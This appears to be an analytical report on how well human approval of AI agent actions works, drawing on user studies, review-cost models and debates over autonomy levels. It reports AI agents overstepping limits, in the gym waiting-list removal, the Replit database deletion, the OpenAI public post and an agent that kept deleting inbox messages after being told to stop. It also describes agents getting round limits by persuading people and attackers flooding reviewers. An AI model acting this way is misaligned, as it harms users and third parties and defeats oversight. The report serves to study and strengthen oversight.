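None of these twelve documents names bounded automation and workflow automation as two modes and requires human approval in both. The phrase "bounded automation" appears in IMDA's framework only as a possible future step for Dayos. A company may still decide that a person must approve every executed action in both modes, but it should not present its own rule as a requirement of the six agencies, IMDA or the law.

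## How well human approval works in practice

A company that has its clerk approve payments relies on her to notice the bad ones. Researchers have tested whether people in similar roles notice problems, first with pilots and more recently with people supervising AI agents. The results depend heavily on what the person sees and how often the software requests approval.

### Pilots who had to consent

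In *Management-by-Consent in Human-Machine Systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents while following instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict, in which either the instruction had incompatible goals or the automation was about to carry out a sound instruction wrongly.

The pilots could refuse, but they often missed the conflict and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did worse when the automation carried out the instruction incorrectly, and worst when it did more than they expected. The forged email from the packaging firm creates a similar problem, because the clerk expects the agent to pay an invoice but not to change a bank account while doing so.

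Olson and Sarter blamed poor feedback from the systems and the difficulty of predicting what the automation would do next. Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation, since the participants were airline pilots flying their own type of aircraft.

### What people miss when they supervise agents

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew some Python to complete six small programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In another two, it contained an error that made the supplied checks fail, and in the last two it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality, so they had reason to read the code or run their own tests.

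Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%, although these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Success also ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a single figure for how well people review code would mean little.

Most participants who missed a defect didn't suspect it. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The agent edited the file directly, so participants were checking finished work before handing it over, which differs slightly from approving an action in advance.

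*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of twelve people each using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agent operates a web browser and asks for approval before irreversible actions. In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once. When the task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. Adding a pizza to a shopping cart went wrong in only one of nine attempts. There, the log listed three added items and the participant believed it, but the cart contained two. A clerk who reads only the agent's account of an invoice could make the same mistake.

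People did better with everyday decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the day's goals. The other seven went beyond those goals, for example by reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. One group of 34 people had to approve or block each action. They blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, taking about eight seconds per decision.

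Some of the approvals that Yan counts as failures may have been genuine consent. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, a step outside the task that many travellers would welcome. Only seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

The lowest figure comes from Anthropic's study, in which paid testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not that it was about approvals. They worked in a test environment, and developers might check commands more carefully when their own files are at risk. Anthropic used the result to justify replacing manual approval as the default, so an independent replication would be valuable.

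| Test | What people reviewed | How common bad cases were | Bad cases stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A coding agent's commands | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code with silent defects | Two tasks in six | 39% |
| *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, short description | Email, document and purchasing requests | Half | 45.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | Everyday actions | 7 in 18 | 59.6% |
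| *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, best screen | Email, document and purchasing requests | Half | 75.8% |

People stopped the smallest share of bad cases in the tests where bad cases were rarest. The tests differ in too many other ways to show that rarity was the cause, but this pattern is a reason for caution because bad cases are rarer in an office than in most of these tests. If 0.5% of the agent's proposed payments are wrong, the clerk sees one wrong payment in every 200.

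### Automation bias and habituation

Automation bias can affect the first request a person sees, whereas habituation develops as people see the same prompt many times and respond to it less and less.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw something like automation bias in people who were checking an agent's finished answers. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent had followed a reasonable process. The study tested three kinds of summary, and people found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process. Similarly, a neat list of six sensible-looking steps could make the payment to the fraudster look more trustworthy, even though one of the steps was the mistake.

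The clearest sign of habituation is in Anthropic's study. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who click quickly may also get through more prompts, which would exaggerate the decline.

People also choose to check less. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed twelve regular users of AI before their experiment. One described examining the system's work at first and stopping once it seemed reliable. Others said they checked more carefully when the stakes were high. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also found that oversight varied with risk, trust and time pressure. This is a sensible way to ration attention if people can tell which cases are risky, but they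 may not recognise the risk in the forged email because it looks like a routine invoice.

A visible failure seems to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. In the programming experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects in the task immediately after a visible failure. When a correct task came in between, they caught 1 of 11. These counts come from a handful of people, and across all the tasks an earlier visible failure made no difference.

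Supervision can also improve people's judgement. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people were less likely to fall for manipulative web designs in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised an agent. But they concentrated on the agent's chosen path and noticed less of the rest of the page. A clerk watching an agent fill in a payment form might check every field but miss a fraud warning at the top of the screen.

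### Why a high acceptance rate proves little

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic suggests that many of them do so by reflex. That may be true, but the approval rate alone can't show it, because careful reviewers also approve nearly everything when few requests are wrong. If 0.5% of proposed payments are wrong, a clerk who makes no mistakes approves 99.5% of them, and a clerk who approves only 97% is refusing many correct payments.

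Suppose two clerks each check 400 invoices a day, two of which are wrong, and each refuses four, for an acceptance rate of 99%. The first clerk reads the invoices and refuses both wrong ones and two sound ones that looked odd. The second refuses four at random, so she stops a wrong invoice about once every 50 days.

Anthropic's comparison of permission requests with plans is better evidence. Its users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, so they are clearly willing to say no. But a plan gives them more to disagree with, and rejecting one may only mean that the user wants a different approach. The comparison also doesn't show how many of the approved commands users should have refused.

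Many users avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% have used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start in that mode. An earlier Anthropic study found that more experienced users rely more on automatic approval. According to jc-aiwiki, a personal collection of notes, new users had all of Claude Code's actions approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 or more sessions. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

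This looks like a move from approval to monitoring with a veto, which is how Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* interprets it. But the product asked for approval by default at the time, so some users may just have been changing a setting they never liked, as Anthropic acknowledges in text reprinted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026). People who distrust the agent may also stop using it before their 750th session.

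Most of this evidence comes from software developers, who may not review everything even when they are in charge. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described spot-checking an agent's work and relying on rules of thumb. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. Users had approved actions automatically in 80 of these, and the prompt contained too little information in 31, with some reports counted in both figures. The reports show how approval fails but not how often, since people rarely report sessions in which automatic approval caused no trouble.

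### What a review is worth

A clerk who misses some errors may still be worth having. On average, the value of a review is

error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error − cost of the review.

The following figures are illustrative. At €0.70, a review costs about as much as one minute of work at €42 an hour.

| Payment | Error rate | Errors caught | Loss per error | Cost of review | Value of review |
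|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary invoice, careful clerk | 0.5% | 80% | €600 | €0.70 | €1.70 |
| Ordinary invoice, careless clerk | 0.5% | 20% | €600 | €0.70 | −€0.10 |
| Large payment, careless clerk | 0.05% | 20% | €200,000 | €0.70 | €19.30 |

When reviewing a day's 400 ordinary invoices, the careful clerk saves the company €680 and the careless one costs it €40. Review breaks even if the clerk catches about 23% of errors. For the €200,000 payment, catching 0.7% would be enough, even though the agent is a tenth as likely to make an error. The experiments alone therefore can't show whether human approval is worthwhile, because that also depends on the size of the loss an error would cause.

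The formula overstates the value of review because it ignores sound payments that the clerk refuses. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, people wrongly refused 8% of harmless requests when shown the short description and 14% when shown the best screen. If the clerk holds up 10% of sound invoices and each delay costs €5, the value of each review falls by about €0.50. The careful clerk still saves €1.20 per ordinary invoice, but the careless one now loses €0.60.

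The formula also treats each review separately, although they all depend on the same person's attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this and argues that sending too many actions to a tired reviewer can make a system less safe. In the invoice office, suppose an error on one of the 40 largest invoices costs €6,000 and an error on any of the other 360 costs €600. If the clerk spends one minute on each of the 400 and catches 20% of the errors, she prevents an average loss of €456 a day. If she spends ten minutes on each of the 40 largest and catches 80%, she prevents €960. Both approaches take 400 minutes and cost €280. Reviewing fewer invoices is better here, but only because the company knows which errors would be expensive and the extra time makes the clerk more accurate.

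An attacker could exploit the same limit by flooding the clerk with harmless requests before sending a harmful one. A company can defend against this by capping how many requests reach one person in an hour and holding the rest.

### Fewer and better prompts

Asking for approval less often and showing more each time are natural remedies, and the evidence for showing more is stronger. But in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, the screens that reduced harmful approvals also took longer to read. The median decision took 16.3 seconds with the short description, 38.6 seconds with the full log, and 33.2 seconds with a screen that arranged the same facts around the consequence. Participants also found both detailed screens considerably more demanding.

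At 33.2 seconds each, the clerk would need about 3 hours and 40 minutes to review 400 payments, but only 22 minutes to review 40. A detailed screen is much more practical if the company first reduces the number of requests.

The facts on the approval screen also have to be right. Software that traced where each file had come from detected 89.2% of 120 points at which an action would have broken the user's rules. A screen that relied on it would have given the reviewer no warning of the rest. An agent's description of an action can mislead the reviewer, by accident or design, so the screen should draw on records that the agent can't alter.

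In their final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new screen that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster than with the original screen, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than they had been with the original screen. With twelve participants, the study could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy, but the extra confidence is a reason to test a new screen before relying on it.

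Reducing the number of prompts didn't help in Yan's experiment. One group of 35 people set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the share of overreach the group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who were asked to approve every action.

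Automatic permission explains only a little of the difference. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the overreaching actions still came to them as prompts. They approved 67% of these (133 of 199), compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. The groups may also have differed from the start, because Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later, without random assignment. And an 18-action session is probably too short for fewer prompts to relieve much fatigue.

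Approving a plan may prevent some bad actions from arising. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising a browser agent with 48 participants. Agents took problematic actions less often under the strategies based on plans, but once such an action became visible, participants using those strategies weren't correspondingly better at stopping it. A clerk who has approved a plan should therefore still see a change of bank details when it comes up.

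*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests letting users distinguish between denying one action and ruling out a whole approach. If the clerk refuses to let the agent update an account number from an email, she probably doesn't want it to try the same update through another tool, but a single "deny" button gives her no way to say so.

### Planted errors, refusals and response times

A company can find out most directly what a reviewer misses by planting errors it already knows about. It could put one false invoice a day in the clerk's queue, with a wrong amount or a new account number, and record whether she refuses it. The software must discard the planted payment even if she approves it. Anthropic took a similar precaution in its study by changing only the text on the testers' screens, so the dangerous command never ran.

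A company needs months of results to get a useful figure. If the clerk catches 16 of 20 planted errors in a month, her true catch rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. After three months at the same rate, the range would narrow to about 68% to 88%. The planted errors should also be rare, since a clerk who expects one in every ten invoices will be more alert than in ordinary work.

They also need to resemble the agent's real mistakes. The clerk may be good at spotting a €48,000 invoice for packaging but poor at noticing that the agent matched a payment to the wrong order. Ghanem gives a way to measure this for AI systems that write and check software, and it carries over to an office. If *b* is the chance that the agent makes an error in a given case and *t* is the chance that the reviewer misses it, the average rate at which errors escape is

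E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t).

The covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive when the cases that are hard for the agent are also hard for the reviewer. Multiplying the two average rates then understates how many errors get through. Ghanem proposes comparing the reviewer's miss rate on the agent's own errors with her miss rate on errors that somebody planted independently. A ratio of 1 means the two fail independently, and a higher ratio means they tend to fail on the same cases.

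Suppose the clerk misses 20% of planted errors and the agent makes an error in 0.5% of payments. If the two were independent, 0.1% of payments would be wrong and still get through. If supplier complaints and bank records later show that the real figure is 0.3%, the ratio is 3, and she is missing 60% of the agent's own errors. The value of her review of an ordinary invoice then falls from €1.70 to €0.50. A company with 100,000 invoices a year could detect the difference between 100 and 300 escaped errors, but a small company probably could not detect the same difference in rates.

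Refusal rates are easier to collect and most useful as a warning. If the clerk refused 2% of payments last year and has refused none since March, either the agent has improved or she has stopped reading the requests. Managers could find out which by planting a few errors. They shouldn't set a target for refusals, because the clerk could meet it by refusing payments at random.

Response times can show that a review was too short. If nobody can open an invoice and compare the account number in under fifteen seconds, an approval after two seconds wasn't a proper check. A long response time is weaker evidence of a proper check, since the clerk may have been doing something else. In the programming experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. But investigating and fixing a defect takes extra time,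 so making everyone wait wouldn't necessarily help them find more defects.

Reviewers' own reports only partly indicate how well they reviewed. Participants were nearly as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed it. They rated themselves as more thorough on the tasks where they succeeded, so asking reviewers what they checked may be more useful than asking how sure they feel. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish good reviews from bad ones, so a company has little reason to collect them.

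Some proposals would use such records as evidence of an agent's safety. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a document in which a bank states how autonomously an agent operates and what controls contain it. If the approval logs show "reflexive acceptance", the bank's claim about autonomy fails, and rightly so, because an agent whose proposals are all accepted reflexively is in practice acting alone. An assessor would need planted errors or response times, as well as the acceptance rate, to apply this test fairly.

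### What approval would have done in three incidents

In the Australian gym case of August 2026, an AI assistant removed another customer from the waiting list without waiting for its user's approval. The Australian Signals Directorate calls this specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its objective in a way that conflicts with the user's intent. An approval request that named the removal would have made the problem obvious.

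The classes it booked outside the permitted period are a harder case. The user may not have known the gym's rule, and she stood to gain from breaking it. User approval does little to protect people whose interests conflict with the user's, so the gym's own software should have rejected the changes. The Directorate therefore advises organisations that build online services to authenticate users properly.

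Replit's coding agent deleted a live database in July 2025. The agent's user, the software investor Jason Lemkin, said he had told it to make no changes without his permission, but nothing in the software made it wait for his approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* attributes the deletion to the agent's excessive access.

Whether a reviewer would have stopped the deletion depends on what the prompt displayed. Almost anyone would refuse "delete the live customer database", but a reviewer shown a technical command might not realize that the database was live, or that the command would delete anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but lets the agent execute whatever code the script contains. Denying the agent write access to live data during development would have been more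 reliable than either kind of prompt.

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that a model built for long tasks had posted publicly against its instructions. The instructions prohibited this outright, so the model had no approval to seek. A reviewer who saw the proposed post beside the instruction would have found it easy to reject. On a long task, however, the instruction may be many hours old when the request arrives, and a reviewer who sees only a harmless-looking post could approve it. For this reason, the better approval screens in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* repeat the user's original restriction.

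In another case Yan describes, a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. The software never gave her a chance to approve or reject the deletions, so a better prompt or more time to think would not have helped.

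## Should greater autonomy ever remove human approval?

Suppose the invoice agent has paid 100,000 invoices in a year with few known mistakes, and the finance director wonders whether the company still needs the clerk to approve anything. One argument that it always will goes like this:

1. Nobody can undo some of the actions that agents execute.
2. Limits set in advance miss cases that nobody foresaw.
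3. A good record doesn't guarantee good behaviour in new conditions or after a change of model.
4. Someone must answer for each action.
5. Therefore, a person should approve an agent's actions before they take effect, however autonomous the agent becomes.

The conclusion could refer to every executed action or only to some kinds, and the premises support the narrower reading much better.

### Actions that nobody can undo

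Some actions are clearly irreversible, such as sending money to a fraudster or emailing one employee's salary to the whole office. In the OpenAI white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues suggest that some decisions, such as large, irreversible financial transactions, may be too important to delegate if there is even a small chance of error.

A company can often make an action reversible. Safin and Balta describe "write staging", in which the agent writes to a draft or pending record that becomes final only at a later step. For example, the company could hold every payment for 24 hours and cancel any that turn out to be wrong.

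Staging a payment helps only if somebody checks it during those 24 hours. Unless the clerk has to release the payment, she can veto it, but it doesn't need her approval. Staging also doesn't help with disclosures, because once someone has read a salary, the disclosure can't be undone.

Irreversibility is a good reason to require approval for some actions, but it doesn't justify requiring approval for changes that anyone can reverse in a minute. It isn't always a sufficient reason either, because an irreversible payment may be tiny.

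### Cases that nobody foresaw

The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, points out that an autonomous system can cause serious harm through steps that each look permissible, such as moving, scanning and opening something. An agent may also find a way around a limit. Shavit and colleagues imagine an agent that is barred from a certain action but allowed to send email, so it persuades a person to take the action for it. A limit on the payment tool, for example, wouldn't prevent an agent from persuading someone by email to make a payment.

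A company can block every kind of action that it hasn't listed, so that anything new fails safely. But this may not stop the payment prompted by the forged email from the packaging firm, because the payment is of an ordinary kind and only its circumstances are unusual. A person may know about those circumstances from a telephone call that no software recorded.

The clerk can also miss a harmful sequence if she approves one innocent-looking step at a time. The possibility of unforeseen cases therefore better supports showing her the whole sequence before the last irreversible step than asking her about each step.

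### What a good record can show

If an agent has done something *n* times without a mistake, the company can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. That limit would be 0.003% after 100,000 error-free routine invoices, but 1% after 300 error-free first payments to new suppliers.

Both figures apply to future cases only if those cases resemble past ones. Shavit and colleagues warn that tests miss many rare real-world situations, and that small failure rates compound over long tasks. An agent that gets each of six steps right 99.5% of the time, with independent errors, completes all six correctly about 97% of the time.

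An agent's past record becomes even less reliable as evidence when its model is replaced. Ghanem wants companies to check again after every model change whether the agent and its reviewer tend to miss the same errors. He also wants only people to decide whether to replace a model.

However, it would be unreasonable to demand a guarantee. Companies let experienced clerks make payments without a second signature, although no employee's record guarantees anything. But an employee rarely changes overnight, whereas a model update can alter how the agent handles all 400 invoices on the same morning. That justifies restoring approval after an update until the company has new evidence, but not keeping it permanently.

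### Who answers for the action

According to Shavit and colleagues, at least one "human entity" should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. They count corporations as human entities, so a company could be accountable for harm from a payment that no individual approved.

Ghanem argues that people must keep three functions: deciding what the system is supposed to do, being accountable for it, and being able to stop it. He says none of these requires a person to approve individual actions.

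The Modern War Institute is less satisfied with this kind of accountability. It argues that if a system acts by default and finishes before anyone can intervene, the commander "owns the consequence but never owned the decision". This objection is serious when nobody has set meaningful limits. It is weaker when a finance director has studied a year of invoices and chosen which kinds the agent could pay, because she did make a decision, even if it wasn't about each individual invoice.

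Approval can also misplace blame. Shavit and colleagues worry about holding a party responsible for harm that it could not reasonably have prevented. A clerk who has to approve 400 invoices a day, with one minute for each, may be in that position. If she approves a wrong payment, the log records her name but not that of the manager who set her workload.

### What "fully autonomous" means to Mitchell and colleagues

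*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, by four researchers at Hugging Face (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), opposes systems that can write and execute their own code beyond predefined constraints. This is a narrower position than the defence of permanent approval that its title suggests.

The paper's scale has five levels. At the first, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths. At the third, it chooses tools and the values to pass to them, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. It creates and runs new code only at the fifth. An invoice agent with a fixed set of tools belongs at the fourth, with or without a clerk's approval, so the paper doesn't argue against building it.

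Mitchell and colleagues examine how autonomy affects fourteen values, including privacy, safety and efficiency. They conclude that risks to people grow as users give up control, though the benefits for some values, such as efficiency, can grow as well. They find no clear benefit in full autonomy and prefer semi-autonomous systems that keep some human control. Their analysis draws on published claims about agents and doesn't measure how often agents at each level of autonomy cause harm.

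They ask for reliable override systems, clear boundaries, and ways to verify that agents stay inside them. They list the lack of human oversight of each action as a source of safety risk and call human judgement essential, particularly for high-stakes decisions, but they don't propose that a person approve every action.

In 1980, computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. This is a good argument for a human check before an irreversible decision, provided the person has evidence from more than one source, which a clerk who reads only the agent's summary of an invoice does not.

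The paper's definition applies less clearly to coding agents. An agent that writes and runs code seems to reach the top level in the paper's table even if a developer approves every command. The written definition adds "beyond predefined constraints", so an agent that runs code freely inside a sandbox might be acceptable. Whether an agent is "fully autonomous" in this sense therefore depends only partly on whether a person approves each action.

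### Too many approvals

The best-supported reason for removing approval is that reviewers have limited attention, so trivial requests can leave them less able to judge important ones. Ghanem therefore hypothesizes that, when volume is high, people will catch more errors by auditing a sample of what a well-bounded agent has done than by approving each action. He reports no new experiment.

Even if he is right, an audit catches errors only after the payment, when the company may not recover the money. Suppose an audit finds 80% of wrong payments but the company recovers only a quarter of that money. The audit saves 20% of the loss, while a mediocre clerk who stops 30% of wrong payments beforehand saves 30%. The audit is more useful if the company also uses it to correct the agent's rules, but it isn't a substitute for approval where money is hard to recover.

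GitLab, which makes software for development teams, argues that an approval step where nobody really reviews the action is worse than none, because it creates false confidence. This is true if a company drops other checks because someone has already approved the action. Otherwise the step mostly wastes time. In either case, the remedy may be to cut approvals from 400 a day to five, and GitLab's argument is not a reason to remove those five as well.

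### Work that cannot wait

Approval also takes time that defenders may not have during a cyber attack. *In an evaporating OODA loop time is of the essence* (2020), an article in the defence-technology publication C4ISRNET, predates the current generation of agents. Using a military model of decision-making (observe, orient, decide, act), it argues that attacks will move too fast for timely human deliberation and recommends giving defensive systems permission in advance.

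Ghanem compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to make it. If an intruder will finish copying a customer database in four minutes and an analyst needs ten to assess the alert, nobody can give informed approval in time. The company has to let software act within limits or leave the task unautomated. His examples of such actions include slowing a burst of login attempts that use stolen passwords and isolating a machine that is sending data out.

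Agents can do useful security work without human involvement. In the final of a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, the rules prohibited human help. The systems found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities and produced accepted patches for 68% of those. They also found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software. But finding flaws in a contest is a different task from deciding whose account to lock when no human is on hand.

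A company shouldn't let the agent decide for itself what is urgent. Fraudulent invoices often demand immediate payment, and an agent that skips approval in urgent cases would pay them without review. The company can instead list the urgent kinds of action in advance, and it can leave supplier payments off the list.

### Correcting mistakes later

If a mistake is easy to reverse, letting the agent act and fixing the occasional error may take less work than checking every action. But somebody has to notice the error and correct it before other people rely on the result.

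Safin and Balta describe a public-sector organisation whose agent classifies incoming documents and emails them to the responsible department. One version of the design required an expert to approve each email. As the classifier became more accurate, the organisation left this approval step out of the production system, which now sends only low-confidence cases to an expert.

The example treats the emails as reversible, partly because recipients can spot a document that has reached the wrong department. This seems too generous. If the document describes an employee's illness, the wrong people will already have read it. The design also provides no expert review when the classifier is confident but wrong. The example shows how human approval can be removed, but it includes no error rates, so it doesn't show whether removing approval was safe.

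### Earning autonomy and losing it again

GitLab recommends widening an agent's autonomy in stages. The agent first makes suggestions, then acts with approval, then acts alone within limits while people handle exceptions. Before each new stage, the company sets a threshold, such as a success rate over enough cases. Once the agent meets it, the company must explain at regular reviews why it hasn't widened the agent's autonomy.

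A guide for software operations teams, *When should a DevOps agent act without human approval*, treats an approval rate of about 95% without changes as a sign that an agent is ready for more autonomy, and about 70% with frequent edits as a sign that it isn't. It sensibly measures each type of action separately. But reviewers may approve almost everything by reflex, so if a company looked only at approval rates, agents with the most careless reviewers would gain autonomy fastest. The guide also recommends tracking whether the outcome was correct, which is a more reliable measure of readiness.

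This evidence becomes scarcer once the agent acts alone, because the clerk no longer approves or refuses its payments. Mistakes are then found only through complaints and audits, so a clean record may just mean that nobody has checked.

A company can make any increase in autonomy expire by default after, say, six months. The agent then has to ask for approval again until a named person reviews its recent record and renews the permission. Shavit and colleagues similarly suggest that agents that run unsupervised for longer than anyone intended could periodically "time out" until a person reauthorises them.

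The two defaults differ most when nobody reviews the agent's permissions. If the finance director leaves in May and her successor never looks at them, the agent would presumably keep its autonomy under GitLab's approach, which sets no expiry date. If permissions expire instead, the clerk may arrive on 1 July to find 360 extra requests in her queue. Expiry is safer only if she has time to read them, and staggering the expiry dates would help.

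GitLab's presumption makes sense for work like sorting documents into folders, where an unnecessary approval wastes time every day and a mistake does little harm. It makes less sense for payments, where one failure could cost more than years of checking, yet the clerk might have to justify keeping approval by pointing to a failure that hasn't happened yet. Whoever wants the agent to make such payments without approval should have to justify it each time the permission comes up for renewal.

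### Actions that need approval at every level

A middle position is to keep approval permanently for some actions and let the agent do the rest within limits. *When should a DevOps agent act without human approval* takes this position, and would require approval for those actions regardless of the agent's record. *Human-in-the-loop patterns for AI agents in Jira*, a guide from the workplace software company Atlassian, likewise rejects the idea that human involvement is "a temporary crutch" for models that aren't yet good enough.

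This position depends on separating what an agent can do from what it may do. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, all of whom work for ExxonMobil companies, use one five-level scale for capability and another for permitted autonomy. An agent's capability sets a ceiling:

permitted level ≤ capability level.

Reviewers then ask whether the risk is acceptable and choose a lower permitted level if it isn't. If the risk is too high even at the lowest level, the company shouldn't deploy the agent in its current form.

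They describe two agents that the company deliberately runs below their capability. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is capable of level four but works at level three, where a person approves consequential actions, because a badly run repair job could corrupt other data. The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 oilfield reports a year. It could act at level three but may only give advice, because nobody can undo a wrong equipment choice once the equipment is down the well.

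At the framework's fourth permitted level, however, people set goals and constraints but don't approve individual actions, even irreversible ones. Zheng and colleagues expect most applications to stay at the first three levels, but a company that accepted the risk could go higher.

They also give a whole system one permitted level, which is awkward for an office agent that both moves meetings and pays suppliers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* proposes separating reading from writing, but that doesn't solve the problem, because both tasks are writes.

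Ghanem instead caps autonomy separately for each kind of action, based on how bad a mistake would be, how easily someone can reverse it, how urgent the action is, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence the inputs. An action can run with full autonomy if it is quickly reversible, has low consequences, has a good independent check and is hard for an attacker to influence. If it fails just one of these conditions, it can still run within limits.

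Suppliers' payments can differ in whether they need approval. When a company pays a long-standing supplier €300, the account number comes from its own records, and ordinary software has matched the amount to an order. The payment fails only the reversibility condition of Ghanem's rule, so on a permissive reading the agent may make it without approval, within limits. A first payment to a new supplier fails at least two conditions and needs approval, because an attacker may also have provided the account number.

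Under such a rule, approval can remain necessary however much the agent improves, because a better model doesn't make a bank transfer easier to recall. If banks began to offer a reliable 24-hour recall, the company would have good reason to reconsider the requirement.

Ghanem also lists decisions that always belong to people. These include changing what the system is meant to do, changing the agent's limits, replacing a model, disabling a control, accepting the remaining risk and signing off an incident. These decisions are the easiest part of a permanent list to defend, since a €5,000 limit doesn't constrain an agent that can raise it.

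### Who writes the list, and what it leaves out

GitLab has designed a settings page on which the owners of a group or project set each of an agent's tools to "always allow", "always ask" or "always deny". The agent cannot see denied tools. This makes the owner's choice explicit, but payments need rules that also cover amounts and payees. With tool settings alone, "always ask" would send the clerk all 400 invoices, and "always allow" would send her none.

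It also matters who writes the list, since developers and vendors both have reasons to keep it short. Ghanem assigns this to an accountable owner independent of the team that builds or runs the models. In the invoice company that could be the finance director, advised by the clerk, who knows which suppliers do change banks. The list should also protect outsiders, such as the gym member who lost a place on the waiting list and had no say in what somebody else's assistant could do.

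When an agent attempts an action that isn't on the company's list, asking a person is a reasonable compromise while the company is still learning what the agent does. If the software allows unlisted actions, the list becomes out of date whenever the agent gets a new tool, but blocking them may stop legitimate work until someone adds a rule. Each answer the person gives can become a new rule. GitLab plans "fail-closed" defaults, which restrict the agent when the software can't determine which rule applies.

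These defaults won't help if a permitted tool is too general. An agent with a web browser can reschedule a meeting or make a bank transfer, and a rule that always allows the browser allows both. It is better for rules to list effects, such as money or private data leaving the company, or somebody losing access. The company then has to give the agent tools narrow enough for software to recognise those effects before they happen.

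The rule also needs to specify when review happens. For agents that work unattended, GitLab (2026) accepts review either before an action or immediately afterwards through an audit trail. Actions on the permanent list, however, must be reviewed beforehand.

### Whether standing authorisation counts as approval

Suppose the finance director gives the agent permission in January to pay matching invoices below €5,000, and in June it pays one for €4,800. Arguably, a human approved the payment, because the director had the right to make that decision and the agent couldn't have paid without it. Ghanem describes such permission as moving the human decision "upstream", and C4ISRNET relies on the same idea for cyber defence. People accept a similar arrangement when they set up a direct debit for electricity, which authorises bills they haven't seen yet.

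If any earlier permission counts as approval, a user who switches off all prompts has approved everything the agent will ever do, and a rule that a human must approve every action would not prevent any action. This is a good reason to distinguish earlier permission from approval of a particular action.

Standing authorisation is better understood as a source of authority. It means that the June payment was authorised and that the director can answer for allowing it, but not that anyone judged the invoice. When cases are similar, her judgement in January may cover nearly everything that matters, though it doesn't cover an account number that changed on the morning of the payment.

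The difference is partly a matter of degree. "Pay the packaging firm €4,800 on the first of each month to this account" leaves very little undecided and is close to approval of each payment, while "Pay any matching invoice" leaves the supplier, the amount and the date undecided. A company that tells its auditors that a human approves every payment shouldn't count the director's January decision as that approval, even if the decision was sensible.

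### A calendar change, an account lockout and a first payment

| Case | If a person approves everything | If approval lapses with a good record | If only listed actions need approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving an internal meeting | One more request, with little benefit | The agent soon acts alone | The agent acts alone within limits |
| Locking an account during an apparent attack | The intruder may finish first | The agent acts alone once tests support it | The agent locks one account temporarily; wider lockouts need approval |
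| Paying a new supplier for the first time | A person checks the supplier and account | The agent may eventually pay alone | A person always checks the supplier and account |

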